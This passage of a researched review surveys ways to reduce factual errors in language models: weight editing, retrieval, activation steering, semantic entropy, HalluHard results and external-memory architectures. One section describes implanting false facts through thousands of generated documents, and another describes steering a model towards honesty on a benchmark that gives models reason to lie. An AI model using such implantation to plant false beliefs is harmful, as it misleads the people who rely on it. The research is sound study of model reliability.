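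The key–value picture suggests why. An edit changes what the model retrieves for one key, but a consequence of the edited fact may be stored under a different key. In the worked example, (0, 1) still returns its old value, which is good if the fact stored there is unrelated to the one that changed, but bad if it follows from it. Even the reverse of a fact needs its own edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives the example of "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", which MEMIT has to process separately.

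### How deeply a model believes an edit

The main alternative to these precise edits, also a patch, is to write many documents that treat the new fact as true and train the model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME that allows only changes that leave a chosen set of existing facts intact. They wanted to know whether a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in pretraining, a property they call belief depth.

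They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. These ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it is true, then had another model generate 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with that description. They trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

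One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

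AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompted models used the false fact in their work but often dropped it under pressure. The models trained on documents mostly used it and kept to it under pressure, except for the most implausible facts. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a similar experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B switched between the false fact and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

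The internal evidence is more mixed. Linear probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true, but they did so after prompting as well as after document training. As a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted the same way. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by document training. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may pick up quirks of the generated documents, which used words of surprise unusually often.

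Variety in the documents seems to matter most for generality. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied but kept their number fixed, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the fact much more in indirect tasks. This fits the key–value explanation, since varied documents train the model on many of the contexts where the fact should matter.

These results are weaker evidence against weight editing than they look. AlphaEdit changes a link between one subject and one object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break a story of several paragraphs into single sentences to use it. A correction to Napoleon's birth year is already a single link of this kind. Slocum and colleagues also found that plausible facts were easier to implant, so correcting an obscure date may be easier than implanting a new law of gravity. Correcting a popular myth could be harder,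 because so much of the training text supports the myth.

Document training has its own drawbacks. Generating the 40,000 documents for each fact cost about $80 with the model used most often, so 1,000 corrections would cost $80,000 before any training. Plausible facts would need fewer documents, since the effect typically appears between 2,000 and 10,000. A model trained this way also tends to bring up its new fact unprompted. After being trained on a false approval history for a drug called Relyvrio, Llama could mention the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each generated document with a special marker reduced this but didn't eliminate it.

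### Thousands of edits in a row

At hundreds to thousands of corrections a day, a model would accumulate 5,000 within days or weeks. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested making edits one after another. With both ROME and MEMIT, the model gradually lost earlier edits and other facts, then suddenly stopped working properly. In a run of 2,000 facts on GPT-J, the model collapsed later with MEMIT than with ROME, but some of MEMIT's edits failed even before the collapse.

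Newer methods withstand more edits, though how many depends on the test. According to *HiEdit* (2026), when existing continual editing methods were used to make 20,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, the model began to lose general and previously edited knowledge after about 5,000. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits to facts about the same subject, where the keys overlap most. Its method, RoSE, continued to outperform competing methods through 40 edits on Qwen2.5 7B, but on Llama 3.1 8B its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

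Whether edits are made together or one at a time matters more than how many there are. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compared making 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B as a batch with making them one after another. Batch editing still worked, while leading sequential methods did far worse. A developer who keeps the original weights could therefore collect corrections and reapply the whole list as one batch. This would lose some of the speed that makes editing attractive, and it wouldn't help with implied facts.

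Researchers are also trying to make successive edits safer. *HiEdit* learns to choose which layers to change for each fact, instead of always using the same ones. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, attribute part of the problem to overfitting to the exact prompt used in each edit. They also train the model on preferences between outputs, and replay old edits so that new ones don't erase them. They report better generalization without a loss of general ability. Other groups have not yet tested these methods as rigorously as Slocum and colleagues did in their work.

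Two of the same researchers have also tried correcting facts without changing the weights. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026) argue in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* that methods which change the weights are unstable over a long series of edits. Their system, LightEdit, retrieves the relevant correction, adds it to the question and lowers the probability of the model's original answer as the model generates its response. They report that LightEdit outperforms existing continual editors on three benchmarks, including CounterFact.

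## The case for patching: steering and checking answers

Knowledge editing requires knowing which answer is wrong and what the right one is. Even LightEdit, which doesn't change the weights, works from a list of corrections. A developer without such a list can still intervene more generally while the model is answering, by pushing its internal activations in a direction associated with true statements, comparing several answers to the same question, or adding a relevant document to the prompt. None of these methods changes the weights, so they avoid the damage that builds up over thousands of edits, and the developer can switch them off at any time.

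### Pushing activations towards the truth

Activation steering is based on the idea that a model may represent the right answer and still output a wrong one. If the activations contain *truthful directions*, a developer could use them to correct the output without knowing the answer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a method of this kind, usually called ITI, and tested it on the open models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. ITI acts on attention heads, the parallel units in each attention module, and has four steps.

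1. Give the model questions with answers attached, some correct and some incorrect, and record what each head outputs at the last token of the answer.
2. Train a linear probe for each head to tell from this output whether the answer was correct.
3. Keep the small number of heads whose probes are most accurate on examples that they weren't trained on.
4. When the model answers a new question, add a multiple of the probe's direction to the output of each chosen head, at every token.

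The probe's estimate that an answer is correct is

p = sigmoid(*d* · *x*)

where *x* is the head's output, *d* is the direction the probe has learned, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 0.5. Steering replaces *x* with *x* + α*d*, where α (alpha) is the strength.

Suppose a head outputs (1, −1) and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Then *d* · *x* is −0.2, and the probe gives a probability of 0.45. With a strength of 5, the output becomes (4, 3), *d* · *x* rises to 4.8, and the probability rises to 0.99. With a strength of 25, the output becomes (16, 19). The probability can hardly rise further, but the output is now far from where it started, and later layers may never have received anything like it in training.

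A probe learns whatever separates correct answers from incorrect ones in its training examples. Researchers disagree about whether this is truth or something that only accompanies truth on the subjects those examples cover.

### How hard to push

No single strength of ITI suits every question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, applied ITI to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at strengths from 5 to 25. The model answered some questions correctly only at certain strengths, which varied by question. It did not answer "What flag is red and has a gold star?" correctly at any of these strengths.

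The LITO system generates an answer at each of five steering strengths. A small neural network then predicts which answers are accurate, based on how the model's last-layer activations change as the strength increases. From the answers predicted to be accurate, LITO outputs the one in which the model has the most confidence. If the network predicts that none are accurate, LITO outputs "I have no comment".

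They score each method by the geometric mean of truthfulness and accuracy, where truthfulness is the share of answers that are either correct or abstentions. If a model answers every question and gets 30% right, it scores 30. If it abstained on half of the questions it got wrong, its truthfulness would rise to 65% and its score to 44, although it would answer no more questions correctly. The results for Llama 2 7B are as follows.

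| Dataset | No steering | ITI at its best strength | LITO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 31.7 | 38.8 |
| SciQ (science) | 65.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 70.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.1 | 49.9 | 49.6 |

The gains from ITI alone are small, and the table overstates them, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose ITI's best strength after seeing how each one scored. They also trained the probes on questions from the same dataset as the test. LITO does much better on Natural Questions, but some of that improvement probably comes from abstaining. Picking the most confident of the five answers scored 31.3, and adding a rule to abstain when confidence was 0.6 or lower raised this to 33.5.

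In 2026, researchers used steering to try to make Llama 3.3 70B more honest. They gave it pairs of system prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception, and found a direction that separates the resulting activations. Adding this direction at every token raised the model's honesty score on MASK, the benchmark that gives models a reason to lie, from 53.6% to 77.1%. It also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The steered model won about 9% of comparisons of general answers, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

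A more selective method changes an activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of the probe's boundary, and reflects it to the other side, so activations near the boundary barely move. This gave an honesty score of 75.5% and a win rate of about 42%, a far better trade-off. Steering is also more promising for honesty than for factual recall, since MASK tests models on things they already represent correctly, but it wouldn't correct errors in what the model has learned.

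Every kind of steering requires access to the model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, but a company that uses a model through another company's interface usually doesn't.

### Comparing layers and comparing answers

Contrastive decoding changes the probabilities of the next token instead of the activations. DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") compares the prediction from the model's last layer with one read out from an earlier layer. It favours tokens whose probability has grown most between the two, on the theory that later layers contribute more factual knowledge. Suppose the last layer gives "1768" a probability of 0.40 and "1769" a probability of 0.35, while the earlier layer gives them 0.30 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding would favour 1768, but DoLa picks 1769 because its probability has grown sevenfold, while that of 1768 has grown by only a third. DoLa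 excludes tokens that have a very low probability in the last layer, because otherwise one that rose from 0.0001 to 0.001 would beat both.

A developer can also leave the model's answers as they are and try to detect which ones are guesses. A model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. But different wording doesn't always mean a different answer, so a useful check has to compare meanings.

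Semantic entropy does this. The developer samples several answers to one question, and a second model groups together those that imply each other. The spread across the groups is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of probability, or of the sampled answers, that falls in group *c*. If every answer means the same thing, *H* is zero. Kuhn and colleagues use the capital-of-France example from the first section, where the model puts 0.5 on "Paris", 0.4 on "It's Paris" and 0.1 on "London". Treating these as three answers gives an entropy of 0.94, which makes the model look quite unsure. Grouping the first two gives 0.33. DeepSeek's three birthdays give 1.10, the highest possible value for three samples. The developer sets a threshold, and above it the system can withhold the answer, add a warning or look the fact up.

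Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' results show why the grouping matters. One method they compared with LITO took a majority vote among the five steered answers but counted answers as agreeing only if their text was identical. On TruthfulQA, where the answers are full sentences, hardly any two were identical, so the method usually chose the answer with the highest confidence.

Sampling more answers takes more compute, although the lightest checks of this kind compare only two. A more serious limitation is that agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the model answers 1768 every time, the entropy is zero and the check misses the error. It also misses a popular myth that the model has learned thoroughly. The check therefore works best on the obscure facts that Kalai and colleagues' theory covers, where the model has no information to draw on and its guesses vary.

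### Looking things up

Retrieval can supply facts that the weights lack or have wrong. A search engine finds passages related to the question, and the system puts them in the prompt. The model needs no special design for this, unlike one that learned during pretraining to depend on lookups.

Retrieval works very well on plain factual questions. With web search, GPT-5-thinking correctly answers 95.1% of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with one undisputed answer each. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, think it has little room left to measure improvement in models that can search.

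Browsing also makes longer answers more accurate. On FActScore, which splits a long answer into separate claims and checks each one, gpt-5-thinking has an error rate of 3.7% without browsing (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*) and 1.0% with it (OpenAI, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). OpenAI measured these rates itself, and the web covers most of the subjects well.

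### Steering against the supplied text

Retrieval only helps if the model uses what it retrieves, so a method that makes a model rely more on its own knowledge could make retrieval less effective. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models.

The researchers gave the models facts that contradict what the models learned in training, then asked questions whose answers depend on those facts. One prompt stated that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. The model then had to name the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. A model that follows the supplied text should work out that Stan Lee's wife, Joan, is an American citizen and answer "German". Each prompt also included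 3, 5 or 10 worked examples, and in one version the model reasoned step by step before answering.

The table gives their results for the smaller model, in percent. The first two columns of figures are from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the third is from FActScore, and the last is accuracy on the supplied facts with ten examples and step-by-step reasoning. TruthX edits the model's hidden states in a learned "truthful space", while ICD contrasts the model with a version that researchers deliberately made hallucinate.

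| Method | True option ranked first | Probability on true options | Claims supported | Follows supplied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 54.7 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 | 26.5 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 69.1 | 66.3 | 60.5 |

Every method made the model worse at following the supplied facts. TruthX, which helped most on TruthfulQA, did by far the most harm, lowering the model's score from 82.5% to 26.5%, a relative drop of 68%. The largest drop Bi and colleagues report is 69.7%.

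The benefits are also less reliable than the drawbacks. ITI did not improve the smaller model's results on these measures of truthfulness. DoLa raised the larger model's FActScore result from 52.5% to 59.8%, but the share of prompts that model responded to fell from 77% to 56%.

The last column is an imperfect measure of truthfulness, since a truthful model arguably should resist a prompt stating that Americans officially speak German. But the text alone doesn't show whether a surprising statement is false or newer than the model's training data. In Bi and colleagues' illustration, the context names a new president, and the enhanced model still gives the old one. HalluEditBench found that putting the correct fact in the prompt was one of the two best ways to fix real errors, a fix that steering could undo.

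These methods may also make the model reason worse, since the questions take several steps. To check, Bi and colleagues used a procedure that splits each question into simpler ones and applies the supplied facts one at a time. The drops in accuracy were mostly larger than without it. With ITI, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 31.5%. They also found that the methods raised the scores of tokens expressing the model's old knowledge and lowered those of tokens expressing the new facts, which supports their explanation that the models rely too much on what they learned in training.

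Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Still, a developer who wants to combine steering with search should test the two together, because separate tests would miss this problem.

### How far does search go?

Questions about birthdays and capitals are an easy test of retrieval, since one web page usually answers them. Fan and colleagues built a harder test, HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions reviewed by experts in each field: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions draw on papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half on papers with between 5 and 30. All these papers date from 2023 or earlier, so they could have been in the models' training data.

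Each conversation has three turns: the model answers an opening question, and then another model plays the user and writes two natural follow-up questions. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations each in law, research and medicine and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each field.

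An automated judge then looks up every claim. It searches the web up to five times and opens the sources, including PDFs, to check whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For instance, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA for the statement that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A judge that saw only search snippets could easily have missed this.

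In programming, the judge instead reads the whole answer and counts it as a hallucination if the code installs or imports a nonexistent package, calls a nonexistent function, or calls a function with invented arguments.

Without search, the 15 model configurations had average hallucination rates from 53.8% to 85.1%. Fan and colleagues also tested two of the models with search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
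|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average rate of unsupported claims for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2. The effect was much larger than ITI's on Llama 2, though on a different test. Even with search, about three in ten of the better system's claims were unsupported, in fields where people act on the answers. The rate was slightly higher with search for GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that search didn't help there.

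Most of the remaining errors concern what the sources contain, not whether they exist. On the research questions, search cut Claude's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Search therefore largely fixes invented references, which the singleton rate couldn't explain. But 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's still went beyond what the cited source supported, down from 83.9% and 73.8% without search.

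This is partly a limitation of the search tools. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the gap between them. If so, Claude's advantage comes more from choosing sources it could read than from reading them more carefully.

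In the three fields that required citations, the error rate rose as conversations went on. The model's input includes its own earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

Reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. In law, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a moderate amount and 25.7% with the most. Claude's rate stayed at about 45% however much it reasoned. More reasoning also led to answers with more claims and sources, which created more chances for error.

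HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so these rates don't measure how often the models say something false. This makes the test especially hard on a model that has to cite from memory. The judge is also imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people had checked by hand, it agreed with them 97.0% of the time about whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on the second question. Both models tested with search are from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. These limitations don't explain away the gap between 1% on FActScore and 30% on HalluHard, and a system can still misreport the right page after finding it.

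In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure things, such as little-known artworks in local galleries, and invented ones, such as artworks that don't exist. The models often abstained on the invented things but tended to guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training text for a guess to have a chance of being right. A system that searches only when the model seems not to recognise something could therefore skip the search for obscure items, where it is most needed.

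Supporters of patching can reply that the remaining errors are the kind a second check could catch. Fan and colleagues' judge already performs such a check by opening the cited source and comparing it with the claim. It costs about a third as much as using OpenAI's web-search model for the same job. The searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of running the judge model. Two people needed around ten hours to check ten answers. Fan and colleagues think more computation and more faithful reading of sources will fix errors in detailed, cited answers. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because new ones keep appearing.

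## The case for a new architecture: keeping facts outside the weights

A search tool gives a trained model pages to read, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned in pretraining. If the search fails, or the model uses the page poorly, the answer can still come from the weights, and Napoleon's birth year may again come out as 1768. Researchers who want a new architecture see the facts in the weights as the real problem. They would leave language and general knowledge in the weights and move names, dates and figures to a separate store, where people can read them, trace them to a source and replace them.

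### Why not keep facts in the weights?

Weights are an inefficient place to store facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model may not learn a fact properly unless it appears at least a few hundred times in training. A model is therefore unlikely to learn a birthday that appears in only one obituary, while a database can store it from that single mention. Weights also mix facts together, so nobody can list what a model holds about Napoleon, and editing one fact can disturb another, as the small example with ROME showed.

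Keeping facts outside the weights could also give developers more control over what a model can answer. Zhao and colleagues think that a restaurant chain's customer-service agent shouldn't be able to answer questions about prescription medicine. Ordinary pretraining can't produce a model with this limit, because it teaches language and facts from the same text with the same loss.

Supporters like this approach because it is general. Editing a model requires knowing which fact is wrong, and a steering vector depends on the questions used to find it. A design that separates facts from language during pretraining should work on any corpus, even if nobody has checked which facts the model would get wrong.

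The idea of an outside store is older than this argument. In 2020, a system called kNN-LM (for "k nearest neighbours") gave a language model a record of its whole training text, with one entry for every token. Each entry pairs a vector that encodes the preceding words with the token that came next. When the model writes, the system finds the entries whose contexts are most similar and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

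*p* = λ *p*(neighbours) + (1 − λ) *p*(model)

Suppose the model gives 1768 a probability of 0.40 and 1769 a probability of 0.35, while the neighbours give them 0.1 and 0.9. With λ at 0.25, the combined probabilities are 0.325 for 1768 and about 0.49 for 1769, so the store corrects the model's answer.

The store is enormous. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, report that for WikiText-103, a corpus of around 100 million tokens, it takes up nearly 500 GB even with the smallest GPT-2. RETRO, a 2022 design, instead retrieves whole chunks of text and feeds them to the model through extra attention layers. Both systems improve predictions, but the weights still store facts too, in a form nobody can inspect.

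### Teaching a model to look things up

Zhao and colleagues' model, introduced in the first section, is designed to prevent that private copy. They originally called it a Large Memory Language Model (LMLM), but in the final version of the paper they changed "Large" to "Limited", which better describes the aim.

They distinguish common knowledge from specific knowledge. Everyone has a mother who gave birth to them at some place and time, so this is common knowledge and belongs in the weights. The name of Napoleon's mother and the place and date of his birth are specific to him, so they belong in the database.

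People can't mark up billions of words by hand, so the researchers had GPT-4o insert lookups in a small sample of passages. Because GPT-4o sees the whole passage at once, it sometimes put a lookup where the preceding words didn't indicate what the query should be. To filter these out, the researchers deliberately undertrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the sample and discarded the 10% of lookups that it predicted worst. They then trained a second Llama model on the rest and had it annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced both the annotated training text and a database of 54.6 million facts.

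During pretraining, the model predicts each next token as usual, but the loss skips some of them:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | all earlier tokens)

- *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability that the model gives it.
- *m*ₜ is 0 if the token belongs to a value returned by the database, or is the marker that closes the lookup. For every other token it is 1.

For example, in the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", annotation inserts a lookup between "on" and "August", so the date appears twice, first as the value the lookup returns and then in the sentence itself. The table below uses invented probabilities and leaves out the opening words and the markers that separate the parts of the query.

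| Part of the text | Probability | In the loss? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens a lookup | 0.5 | Yes | 0.69 |
| "Napoleon" (entity) | 0.9 | Yes | 0.11 |
| "Birth Date" (relation) | 0.8 | Yes | 0.22 |
| "August 15, 1769" (returned value) | 0.0001 | No | 0 |
| "August 15, 1769" (in the sentence) | 0.97 | Yes | 0.03 |

The total loss is about 1.05. Nearly all of it comes from the query, so training mostly improves the model's queries. The second copy of the date adds little because the model only has to copy it from the database's reply. On the plain sentence, a model without the date in its weights would have to predict it unaided, for a loss of −ln 0.0001, or 9.2, and training would reduce that loss by storing the date in the weights. The same would happen if the loss included the returned value.

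The mask changes the training objective, and it seems to work. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues trained models on facts about invented authors and tracked how well they could predict the values. With an ordinary loss, the models soon learned them. With the mask, the loss on those values stayed high, which suggests that the weights hadn't stored them. The model still needs the database to supply those facts, and without the mask it would keep a second copy of them in its weights.

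### What the lookups achieve

Zhao and colleagues trained each design twice on the same Wikipedia text, once with lookups and once without. The largest model had 382 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Lookups raised its share of supported claims on FActScore, a test in which models write short biographies, from 14.0% to 31.9%. Llama 2 7B, 18 times as large, scored 34.0%. On T-REx, which tests whether models can complete factual statements, such as one giving a person's occupation, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 58.1%.

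When the researchers disconnected the database, these scores fell to 12.8% and 38.5%. The second score is well below the ordinary model's 52.0%, so the weights hold fewer facts. They still hold some, because a model with no facts could hardly complete 38.5% of the statements.

The models with lookups were also better overall at predicting new Wikipedia text, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) about two points lower on average. Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning to look up specific facts is easier for a model than memorising them.

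Deleting facts also worked well. The TOFU benchmark requires making a model forget some of 200 invented authors, which with LMLM means deleting their entries from the database. Afterwards, a statistical test found no detectable difference between the model's answers about those authors and the answers of a model that had never trained on them, and the LMLM model did as well as before on everything else. The best competing method, which changes the weights, damaged other abilities. For this test, the researchers adapted an existing 1-billion-parameter Llama model to use lookups, and they assumed that the database contained every fact to be forgotten.

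Replacing a fact is just as simple, but updating the facts that depend on it is harder. If an editor changes Lionel Messi's club, the entry for his league stays the same. A similar problem arises when editing the weights, but with a database the editor can list every entry about Messi and check them.

It is less clear that LMLM beats ordinary retrieval. With a 355-million-parameter model, it scored 23.9% on FActScore, against 20.1% for a model given four relevant Wikipedia articles in its prompt. On T-REx, retrieval scored higher, 75.8% to 58.7%. The comparison may be unfair in either direction, because the scores reported for the retrieval model without any articles are those of OpenAI's original GPT-2, not the version that Zhao and colleagues trained on Wikipedia.

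### From records to free text

LMLM stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value. This format suits birthdays, but much of what people want to know doesn't fit it. The model's query also has to match the wording of the stored record closely enough to find it. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. "Co" stands for continuous, because the query is now a list of numbers instead of words.

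When the Co-LMLM model needs to state a fact, it emits a marker. The system finds the stored vector most similar to the model's internal activations at that marker and inserts the text attached to that vector. The model then continues writing. The stored text can be any phrase from the corpus, word for word, with a link to the document it came from.

The search works only if the model's activations at "Napoleon was born on" resemble those at other places where his birth date comes up. To train this, Feldman and colleagues pair every marked fact with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and run the question through the same model. An extra loss then rewards a match between each fact's vector and the vector of its own question:

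loss = −ln [ exp(*s*/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ₖ/τ) ]

Here *s* is the similarity between the fact and its own question, the sum runs over all the questions in the training batch, and τ (tau) is a constant set to 0.07. Suppose the batch has only one other question, "When was Wellington born?", and the similarities are 0.5 for the right question and 0.4 for the wrong one. The fraction is then 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If training raises the first similarity to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.06. Feldman and colleagues add this term, with a weight of 0.25, to a next-word loss that leaves out the facts, as in LMLM. They also apply it in the other direction, from questions to facts.

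With 360 million parameters and Wikipedia as the training text, Co-LMLM answered 46.5% of PopQA's questions about obscure subjects, against 26.6% for a rebuilt and improved version of the older record-based design and 16.2% for an ordinary model. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the scores were 21.2%, 5.6% and 0.3%. On T-REx, the two lookup designs tied at this size, and the older one was slightly ahead at 135 million parameters.

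The vector queries seem to account for much of the gain. A variant that used the same annotated text but wrote its queries as ordinary questions scored 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 21.7% for Co-LMLM, and took 13 times as long to form each query. The drawback is that people can't read a vector as they can the query "Napoleon, Birth Date", so they have to judge it by what it retrieves.

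Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7% is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. This is weak evidence about the architecture, because the benchmark is meant to measure what models know without looking anything up, and Co-LMLM looks things up. The more natural comparison is the earlier figure of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search, although that was on the original SimpleQA.

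A better test compares Co-LMLM with an ordinary model of the same size that has a search step added. Feldman and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models mainly on educational web pages and gave some of them four passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia. The scores are percentages.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
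| Ordinary with search | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with search | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Each approach does better on two of the four tests, and Co-LMLM with search does at least as well as anything else in the table. These results support combining the two more than replacing one with the other. A stronger search engine might have changed the result, since keyword search is an old and simple method.

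The new design doesn't seem to weaken other abilities much. On five tests of common sense and simple science, Co-LMLM trained on web pages averaged 55.1%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model. The version trained on Wikipedia did slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart, averaging 40.6% compared with 41.8%.

### Memory inside the model

Two other designs keep the store inside the network. One is *ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), in which every layer can draw on a bank of one million entries. Each entry is a string of up to 16 tokens, so a person can read it. A fifth of the bank holds verified facts that stay fixed during training, which can update the rest.

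Comparing a query with a million keys at every layer would be slow, so Yu and colleagues build each key from one of 1,000 first halves and one of 1,000 second halves. The model compares each half of its query with 1,000 half-keys, which takes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million, and then chooses among the 16 best candidates.

After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, ExplicitLM could supply the missing part of a stored fact 73.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for an ordinary transformer. But the test questions came from the bank's verified facts, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, so only ExplicitLM had access to the answers. In the smallest run, with 10,000 examples, the ordinary model scored an oddly low 7.9% on what Yu and colleagues describe as a choice between the right answer and five wrong ones, where guessing would give about 17%.

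The paper's most useful experiment replaced the model's top retrieved entry with the best possible one at two important layers. Accuracy on the same task rose only from 79.1% to 81.0% after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, so the model still failed almost a fifth of the time even with the right entry. Co-LMLM, which puts the retrieved text directly into the sentence, rarely has this problem.

MLP Memory instead replaces the readable store with a neural network. Wei and colleagues build a kNN-LM store, then train a separate network with 1 billion parameters to imitate the store's output. An MLP is a simple kind of neural network, similar to the feed-forward modules that ROME edits. By their figures, a store for 5 billion tokens would take 40 TB, while the network takes 4 GB. The system starts answering 2.5 times as fast as one that retrieves documents.

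They attached this network to two 7-billion-parameter models. Averaged over five sets of questions, accuracy rose by 12.3% for Mistral and 7.8% for Llama 2, relative to each model's starting accuracy. On HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, accuracy rose by about ten points for dialogue and question answering but only two for summaries. These are useful gains on the largest models in this group, but the network stores the facts in weights again, where nobody can read or replace them. It also attaches to a finished model, which makes it closer to a patch than to an architectural change, as the first section defined those terms.

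The table collects the main results, in percent.

| System | Parameters | Baseline | Test | Baseline score | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | 382 million | Same design, no lookups | FActScore | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| LMLM | 382 million | Same design, no lookups | T-REx | 52.0 | 58.1 |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | Same design, no lookups | FActScore | 10.0 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM | 360 million | Same design, no lookups | T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 |
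| ExplicitLM | Not reported | Ordinary transformer | Completing stored facts | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| MLP Memory | 7 billion + 1 billion | The 7-billion model alone | WebQA (an unusually large gain) | 29.3 | 37.5 |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same test. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt LMLM with improvements and trained it on about twice as much text, but their version scored 22.9% on FActScore, below the 31.9% in the original paper. The two groups used different prompts and different models to judge the answers.

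### Replacing next-word prediction altogether

All of these systems still predict the next word. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that this is the mistake. His best-known argument is about how errors build up. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, and these chances are independent, then an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

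(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e* is 1%, a 100-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time.

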